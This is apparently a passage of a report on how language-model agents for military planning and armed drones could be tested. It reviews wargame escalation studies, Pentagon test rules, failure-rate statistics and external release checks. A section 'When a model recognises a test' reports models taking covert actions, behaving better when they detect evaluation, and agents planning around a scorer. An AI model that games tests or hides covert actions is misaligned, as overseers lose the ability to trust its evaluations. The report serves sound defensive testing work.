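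The game's rules also rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A leader who made concessions would usually have lost territory, so the refusal to concede may simply have been good play. In a real crisis, territory gained by destroying several cities would not be worth having.

Some of the prompts also encouraged escalation. In the scenario where Gemini 3 Flash chose nuclear war, both leaders were told that "success requires decisive nuclear action". Another scenario included a warning about the regime's destruction and the statement that "all options must be considered".

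Payne's finding that GPT-5.2 escalated further in games with a deadline is more useful for military testing. In games without a deadline, the model's highest escalation level had a median of 175, which means moving nuclear weapons forward without using them. In games with a deadline, the median was 900. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline but won 75% of those with one. Payne concludes that a model may look safely restrained in one setting and become dangerously aggressive in another.

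The deadline may not be the only cause. The games with deadlines also had different stories, including an expected nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government. Payne acknowledges that the experiment can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story. Separating them would require running the same story with and without a deadline.

### Prompts, roles and missing people

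Payne considers the objection that the Cold War setting steered the models towards escalation. He replies that models learned strategy from human writing and need a recognisable setting to draw on it. He also had each model play both sides, and found that the three models behaved very differently with the same instructions. This is good evidence that the prompts did not fully determine the models' behaviour. It shows that some models are more aggressive than others in this game, but not how aggressive any of them would be with neutral instructions and different scoring.

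The roles in the prompts may explain some of the models' apparent personalities. Payne calls Gemini 3 Flash "The Madman" because it treated unpredictability as a strategy, but the briefing for one of the two leaders described him as unpredictable and "intuitive with bravado", and Gemini repeated that phrase when it explained its decisions. Claude Sonnet 4 also mentioned its "unpredictable reputation" when it played this leader. Similarly, Drinkall's instructions described Oceana as ready to escalate and inclined to see diplomacy as stalling. Drinkall's measures combine all six countries, so they don't show how many civilian strikes came from Oceana following its instructions.

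Results from people playing the same games would help in judging the models' behavior. Drinkall notes a hypothesis that highly abstract, computer-assisted war games tend to escalate because they hide the harm to people. If that is right, human players might also have used nuclear weapons in Payne's game. Payne instead compares the models with history, in which nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. That comparison is unfair to the models, because real leaders knew that real people would die. But this doesn't show that officers would have done as badly as the models in Drinkall's simulation.

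The newer experiments partly match the 2024 findings. Payne's models escalated readily, as several of Rivera and colleagues' models had, and GPT-5.2 was highly sensitive to the scenario. Models from different companies still behave differently. The newer experiments don't repeat Lamparth and colleagues' comparison with experts, so they can't show whether current models are more aggressive than people. Because they used different games from the earlier studies, they also can't show whether models have become more or less aggressive since 2024.

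Even the newer results are dated, because companies have since replaced most of the leading models that Drinkall, Payne, and Li and colleagues tested. Behaviour can change sharply between versions, as it did in OpenAI's tests of whether its models stay within their permitted scope. An armed force can't assume that a newer model will be safer, because OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over problems with staying within scope.

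Drinkall argues that biases are hard to remove and so may survive when a company retrains a model for military use. This is plausible, but retraining could also teach a model to follow the rules of engagement more reliably, or to stop refusing requests it ought to refuse. Only tests of the version that the armed force will use can show how retraining has changed its behavior.

### Advising a commander and attacking from a drone

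All these experiments are closer to staff work than to controlling a weapon. The models read descriptions and answered in writing, with no camera images or moving targets. A planner who asks a model for a course of action can read the answer, check the target and consult a lawyer. The results are therefore most relevant to software such as Maven and the Pentagon's Agent Network, and they are a good reason to check its proposals carefully.

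A model that controls an armed drone makes narrower decisions than the models in these simulations. It may only have to decide whether a vehicle is the launcher named in its orders and whether to continue, wait or turn back. It can't bomb a city or start a nuclear war if its tools don't allow it, so the most alarming simulation results may overstate its risks. But it faces problems that the simulations leave out, such as smoke, motion and a civilian lorry that looks like a launcher. The drone-control benchmarks include images and movement, but they test whether a model reaches its target and don't test its judgement about whether to attack.

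The closest evidence comes from the three small models that Li and colleagues ran on a gaming laptop, as a stand-in for military hardware with limited memory and power. They also compressed the models by storing their adjustable numbers in fewer bits, which saves memory and may be necessary on a small computer. Compressing from 16 bits to 4 reduced legal compliance from 38.5% to 14.5% for Qwen3.5-4B and from 31% to 7.5% for Llama-3.2-3B. Scores for military quality also fell, but proportionally less. A developer who checked only whether the compressed model still produced sensible plans could miss much of the loss in legal compliance.

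The small models were also slow, taking an average of 17 to 20 seconds to produce a plan even after compression. A drone flying at 15 metres per second would cover 255 to 300 metres in that time. A drone agent would not normally have to write a full plan before each movement, so it could respond much faster. But responding faster would leave less time to reason about the law, and written reasoning improved compliance in the models that could do it.

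Park and colleagues' drone benchmark also tested Qwen3.5-4B. Its success rate there and its compliance score come from different tasks and conditions, so multiplying them would not reliably estimate how often the model would carry out a lawful attack. Claude Opus 4.6's score of 92% shows how often it respected legal constraints when a written scenario contained the relevant facts, but not whether it would recognise a hospital in images from a drone's camera.

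## How a language-model component would be tested before use

Before a military lets a language model direct armed drones, it needs evidence about the whole weapon system, including its operators. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons requires such evidence but does not specify how much.

### What the directive demands

The directive requires verification, validation and realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it does what its users need. If the specification requires a drone to find 95% of the launchers in a set of pictures that contains no civilian lorries, the drone could pass verification and still fail validation because it mistakes lorries for launchers. Developmental tests take place while engineers are building the weapon. In operational tests, ordinary soldiers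 use it in conditions close to a real mission.

The Department of Defense wants these tests to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as anticipated against an enemy who adapts. Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour and show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct any they find. These duties apply however the department buys the weapon. The waiver for urgent military need does not remove the duty to test.

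The directive sets no maximum failure rate. It calls for reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" and has the under secretary for research and engineering oversee the setting of minimum thresholds. An agent that refused every order would make no unintended attacks but would still fail under the directive's definition, so testers also have to count the lawful missions it doesn't complete.

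### Guidance that leaves out language models

The Department of Defense manual *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (December 2024) gives detailed instructions for operational tests of AI. As issued, it does not apply to generative AI, which includes language models, or to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The Pentagon's testing office planned to add both once test procedures had matured. The directive still requires a language model in a weapon to pass rigorous tests.

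Much of the manual would still be useful. For example, it requires testers to evaluate the AI together with its operators and the rest of the weapon, and to consider the effects of compressing a model to fit a smaller computer. Compression sharply reduced legal compliance in the small models that Li and colleagues tested.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers tests during development. Slides about it from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, list reasons AI is hard to test: nobody can fully predict its outputs, the outputs are rarely repeatable, and even undetectable changes to the input can alter them. Researchers are still developing test methods. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (2024), which included a language-model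 use case, called for more study of metrics, data and how to balance competing objectives.

In 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for software that could test agents and run adversarial and human-in-the-loop tests, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*. Allied guidance is more general. Britain's JSP 936, a 2024 rulebook on dependable AI in defence, requires teams to manage AI risks throughout a system's life, and NATO's revised AI strategy of the same year calls for alliance-wide testing arrangements, but neither sets a failure rate for weapons.

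### A test programme in eight stages

Suppose an armed force wants an agent to direct four drones against a rocket launcher that an officer has marked on a picture. It would make sense to run the cheapest tests first, so that most faults appear before anything flies. The pass criteria in the table are examples, because no public standard sets them.

| Stage | Evidence | Example of a pass criterion |
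|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the authorised scope | A list of permitted actions and unacceptable outcomes | Every unacceptable outcome has a test that would detect it |
| 2. Test the model alone | Answers to thousands of orders and pictures | The model keeps to the marked target or asks, however the officer words the order |
| 3. Simulate the sensors and tools | Complete missions, including rare and dangerous ones | No unacceptable outcome in 3,000 varied missions, and at least 90% of the launchers found |
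| 4. Add real hardware | Response times, overheating and lost messages | The stop command works even when the model has frozen |
| 5. Fly with inert payloads | Behaviour in real weather, dust and jamming | No unacceptable outcome, and results close to those of the simulation |
| 6. Test operators and system together | How often crews notice errors and stop the drones in time | Crews catch all 59 planted errors |
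| 7. Monitor in use | Logs, aborted attacks and damage assessments | A single unintended attack grounds every copy |
| 8. Retest after changes | Differences between the old and new versions | The new version passes every stage that the change could affect |

The unacceptable outcomes would include attacking anything except the marked launcher, attacking outside the permitted area or after the deadline, continuing after a stop command, and altering the logs. Charnetzki (2025), in *T&E of AI Enabled System Case Study*, derived tests from such a list for a language model that answers questions from retrieved documents. One hazard was that a user would rely on the system too much or too little. Charnetzki found it difficult to make the set of hazards complete enough, and this would be harder for an agent that can invent its own intermediate steps.

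To test the model alone, testers could word the same order 100 ways, send each version 30 times, and count how often the model picks a different vehicle or omits the deadline. The Pentagon's manual requires some test data that developers never see and that has nothing in common with the data they used. Suppliers of commercial models rarely disclose all their training data, so testers would have to write new cases. They should run these cases on computers the supplier cannot access, or the cases could end up in the next model's training data.

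In simulation, testers can put a school bus beside the launcher or cut the radio link at the worst moment without endangering anyone. The simulated mission should continue after the agent appears to have succeeded. Park and colleagues end a simulated flight at the first valid declaration of arrival, which is efficient for measuring navigation, but a weapon test must also check whether the drones stop.

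Tests on real hardware reveal delays that a simulator may leave out. Park and colleagues report each model's median response time, which is useful for comparing models but doesn't show rare long waits. If one answer in a hundred takes 15 seconds, a drone flying at 15 metres per second travels 225 metres before that answer arrives.

In the live flights, a dummy payload records where and when the drone would have released its weapon. A separate team plays the enemy, using decoys and smoke. Sixty flights without a failure would show only that the failure rate is probably below 5%, so the live flights mainly check the simulator's accuracy. If the agent loses its target in 4% of simulated flights but 20% of real ones, the 3,000 simulated missions are weak evidence of how the real weapon would perform.

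The crews in the test should come from ordinary units and have a realistic workload. They need to catch all 59 of 59 planted errors to show, with 95% confidence, that they catch more than 95% of such errors. The test should last longer than one afternoon, because automation bias may grow after a crew has seen hundreds of correct proposals from the system.

Once the weapon is in use, the Pentagon's manual calls for detecting changes in the data it receives and for a way to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. In a war, often nobody finds out whether a burnt vehicle was the right target, so a low number of recorded errors may only mean that few strikes were investigated. Monitors can also track how often the agent asks for help, aborts an attack or proposes something that an officer rejects. A sudden change in any of these rates would be reason to investigate, even before anyone confirms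 a mistake.

Finally, the directive requires new tests after changes, to check that critical safety features have not degraded. It also requires extra tests for each new "operating state" when the testing office orders them. Engineers can list the states of conventional software, such as searching, tracking and returning. A language model may behave differently after someone adds one sentence to its standing instructions, even if its list of states has not changed. It is safer to treat the model, its instructions, its tools and its settings as one version, and any change as a new version. Testers can then run the old and new versions on the same missions and examine every difference. If a supplier hosts the model, the contract has to prevent the supplier from updating it without notice.

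### Why 3,000 clean trials

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 mission in 1,000 ends in an unacceptable outcome, an armed force would need about 3,000 independent missions without a failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent missions without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. For small *p*, this happens when *np* is about 3, so the bound is about 3/*n*, which is 1 in 1,000 after 3,000 missions.

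A weapon that fails on average once in 1,000 missions would have about a 5% chance of passing a test of 3,000 missions with no failures. If one mission fails, the calculation has to include the chance of exactly one failure as well as none. The combined chance falls to 5% when the expected number of failures, *np*, is about 4.74, so the armed force needs about 4,700 missions with no more than one failure. If two missions fail, it needs about 6,300.

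Testers should choose the number of missions and permitted failures beforehand. Suppose they plan 3,000 missions, see one failure, and then extend the test to about 4,700. A weapon that fails once in 1,000 missions would pass under this flexible rule 7.6% of the time, not 5%. If engineers repair the fault, the repaired agent is a new version, and testers should restart the count.

The test can also reject a reliable agent. An agent that fails once in 10,000 missions on average has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 missions and being rejected. If the testers plan from the start to run about 4,700 missions and allow one failure, the chance of rejecting this agent falls to 8%.

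The evidence on current systems is far from this level. Ramos Silva and Burke's geofence held in all 110 simulated trials, which puts the upper bound on its failure rate at about 2.7%. If one of Park and colleagues' models had succeeded in all 160 of its simulated flights, the bound would have been about 1.9%. That figure would have been too optimistic, because the flights were 80 missions flown twice each rather than 160 independent trials.

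Repeating a mission gives less information than flying a new one. Suppose the 3,000 missions are 30 scenarios flown 100 times each. If low sun on wet snow confuses the agent and none of the 30 scenarios includes it, repetition will not reveal the fault. The correlation *ρ* between repeats of a scenario is 0 if their results are independent and 1 if their results are always the same. For *n* missions with *m* repeats of each scenario, the effective number of trials is roughly *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

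| Correlation between repeats | Effective number of trials | Approximate upper bound if none fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 275 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 30 | 10% |

Testers who see no failures cannot measure this correlation from the results, so they have to make the scenarios as varied as they can. Even a proven failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high for a mass attack. If each of 200 drones has that chance of attacking the wrong object, independently of the others, at least one will do so in about 18% of raids.

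### Why language models are harder to test

A language model's answers vary, so one correct answer proves little. If an agent chooses the wrong vehicle in 2% of its runs on a particular scene, testers need about 150 runs of that scene for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. Engineers can reduce the randomness, but the answers can still vary because a drone never receives exactly the same picture twice.

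Language models tend to agree with their users, so the wording of a message can also change the result. Given the same picture, a model may be more likely to confirm a target when an officer writes "This is definitely the launcher, confirm" than when the officer asks "Is this the launcher?" Testers should therefore include messages in which the officer is confident but wrong.

The number of possible inputs is practically unlimited. Ten conditions, such as light, weather and distance, with five values each give almost 10 million combinations. A few dozen well-chosen tests can cover every pair of values, which is one idea behind the combinatorial testing that the Pentagon's manual recommends. However, these tests can miss a fault that appears only when three conditions combine, and the range of possible radio messages can't be reduced to five values.

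A model's written reasoning may help testers find faults, but it may not describe what caused an action. Suppose the agent writes that it attacked a launcher because a sensor had tracked the launcher without interruption. Testers can repeat the mission with a gap in the tracking record and everything else unchanged. If the agent still attacks and still mentions continuous tracking, its explanation was wrong.

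### When a model recognises a test

Models sometimes recognise that they are in a test and behave better because of it. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained two OpenAI models to reason about rules against covert actions, such as breaking a rule and hiding it. Across 26 tests, the training reduced the rate of covert actions by one of the models, o3, from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' reasoning sometimes mentioned that they were probably in a test, and further experiments indicated that this awareness made covert actions less likely. The training may therefore have improved the models' behaviour less in real use than in the tests.

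Anthropic found something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that autumn. When its researchers suppressed internal signals associated with artificial scenarios, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents spent days planning around a check they expected the automatic scorer to make. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra had more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, so testers can't assume that a model has missed the signs of a test because its reasoning doesn't mention them.

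Many clues could reveal to an agent that it is on a military test range, such as plywood trucks, perfect maps and orders unconnected to earlier operations. Suppose an agent makes an unacceptable choice once in 10,000 missions when it recognises a test, but once in 50 when it does not. It would have a 74% chance of completing 3,000 recognised trials without an unacceptable choice. That result would accurately reflect its behaviour on the range, but not its much higher failure rate when it does not recognise a test.

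The danger that a model will recognize a test and behave differently is probably greater for an orchestrator that reads reports and orders than for a small model that only sees camera images. Testers can make the range more realistic by using records of past missions, including their spelling mistakes and contradictions. They can also run the agent alongside a real operation without letting it control anything, then compare its proposals with what the officers did. This second method removes most of the artificial clues, but some doubt remains because the agent never sees the consequences of its own choices.

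### Limits enforced outside the model

Tests of the model would have less to prove if the agent could only request a weapon release and separate software, which the agent cannot change, decided whether to permit it. This software would check a few facts and ignore the agent's arguments.

| Limit | What ordinary code can check | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Whether the target's coordinates are inside the boundary | Whether the enemy is faking the satellite signal |
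| Deadline | Whether the clock shows a time before 14:40 | Whether the situation changed at 14:20 |
| Number of attacks | Whether the drones have used up their allowance | Whether the earlier attacks hit the right objects |
| Marked target | Whether the officer approved this track number | Whether the sensor has confused two vehicles |
| Stop command | Whether a verified order to stop has arrived | Whether jamming has blocked one |

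Five yes-or-no checks have 32 possible combinations of results, only one of which should permit a release. Engineers can test all 32, but they can't test every possible input to a language model. They should also run simulations in which an agent with realistic tools tries to get around the checks.

A designer could add an independent monitor, such as a different kind of sensor with its own recognition software, to catch an attack on the wrong lorry in the right valley. If the agent proposes a wrong attack in fewer than 1 in 1,000 missions and the monitor misses fewer than 1 in 10 of those, a wrong attack would get through in fewer than 1 in 10,000 missions. Showing this directly would take about 30,000 test missions with no wrong attack getting through. Testing the parts separately would take about 3,000 missions in which the agent proposes no wrong attack, plus 29 wrong proposals that the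 monitor catches without a miss. This would give at least 90% confidence that both bounds hold.

If an agent completes 3,000 missions without a mistake, testers have no real wrong proposals to test the monitor with, so they have to invent some. If the agent's real mistakes are harder to spot than the invented ones, the monitor will miss a larger share of them than the test suggested. A monitor built on the same language model as the agent may miss nearly all of them.

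Under default abort, the drones break off the attack unless every check succeeds in time, so they abandon the target if the model freezes, answers late or disagrees with the monitor. Testers can switch off the model at random moments and see whether the drones always turn away. They also have to check where the drones go, since a drone that carries explosives may be dangerous wherever it lands. Default abort is less suitable for a ship's gun facing a missile, where holding fire may kill the crew.

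### Who checks the tests

The Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E) has lost much of its staff. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to remove functions that the law did not require. The authorised civilian positions listed in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) fell from 89 that May to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The land warfare team went from 19 positions to 5. Remaining staff told GAO that they had been given more programmes, or ones outside their expertise, and that the armed forces were now more likely to get weapons with undocumented shortcomings.

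The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some removals may be harmless, because some of the programmes had been cancelled or merged, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office said it had continued to provide rigorous and independent evaluations. But Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that the office's list in February 2026 included only 15 programmes from a fast route for buying new weapons. An armed service must still test a weapon that is not on the list, but the office may not check whether the tests were good enough.

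The directive makes the Pentagon's digital and AI office responsible for guidance on testing AI in weapons. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because staff were busy writing guidance on generative AI. The government has since renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent's *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) found in November that the office's website named only two of its leaders, making it harder for outsiders to tell who is responsible for the guidance.

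The Pentagon wants new models faster. Under its January 2026 strategy, a main criterion for future purchases is whether suppliers can deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). A new board can waive requirements that are not in a statute. The directive is policy, so the board could perhaps waive its testing rules, though no public case is known. The Pentagon also argues in the strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Kraus, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, 2026).

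A December 2025 law requires the Pentagon to create an assessment framework with testing procedures and apply it to all its major AI systems, according to Kraus. Klare (2026) reports in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that President Trump's June memorandum requires testing, evaluation, validation and verification of AI across the national security agencies.

Thirty days is enough for only part of the test programme. Missions in Park and colleagues' benchmark last at most five minutes. With that limit, 3,000 simulated missions would take no more than 250 hours, or about a day on ten simulators. The Pentagon has a project called Ender's Foundry to speed up such simulation and testing, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). But ten live flights a day for 30 days would give only 300, enough for an upper bound of 1%. Planning staffs could get new models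 quickly while armed drones kept an older, better-tested version.

### Can any test programme cover a war?

Sceptics can argue that no affordable test programme covers everything that happens in a war. The Pentagon's developmental testing office comes close to conceding this in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, which describes comprehensive testing as "very challenging" because machine-learning systems often react chaotically to small changes in their input.

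A failure rate also applies only to the mix of situations that the testers chose. Suppose an agent fails in 0.01% of missions in open country and 5% of missions in villages. If 1% of the test missions take place in villages, its overall failure rate is 0.06%, which is below 1 in 1,000. If the fighting then moves and 30% of missions take place in villages, the rate rises to 1.5%, about 25 times as high, although the agent has not changed. An enemy who learns about the weakness will try to fight in villages.

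Supporters can reply that an armed force could approve the agent only for narrow conditions, such as one type of launcher, in daylight, in a valley that civilians have left, for two hours. Testers could cover those conditions much more thoroughly than a whole war, and ordinary code could enforce the area and the time limit. Armies also send soldiers into situations that no exercise covered, so requiring complete test coverage would hold the agent to a higher standard than soldiers.

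The reply is convincing for missions whose limits someone can check. Code cannot confirm that the valley is still empty, so a person or a separate sensor would have to keep watching for civilians, and the drones would have to abort if that monitoring stopped. The comparison with soldiers is weaker, because every copy of an agent may make the same mistake in a situation that was not tested.

Narrow missions also weaken the case for using a language model. Its main advantage is handling vague reports and unexpected events, which are also the hardest conditions to test. For a mission against one type of launcher in an empty valley, an image classifier and ordinary guidance software may be enough, and they would be much easier to test. The language model could still turn the officer's order into an area, a deadline and a marked target before take-off. The officer could check these on a map, and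 tests of the model would then only need to show that it translates orders correctly and prompts the officer to clarify any that are unclear.
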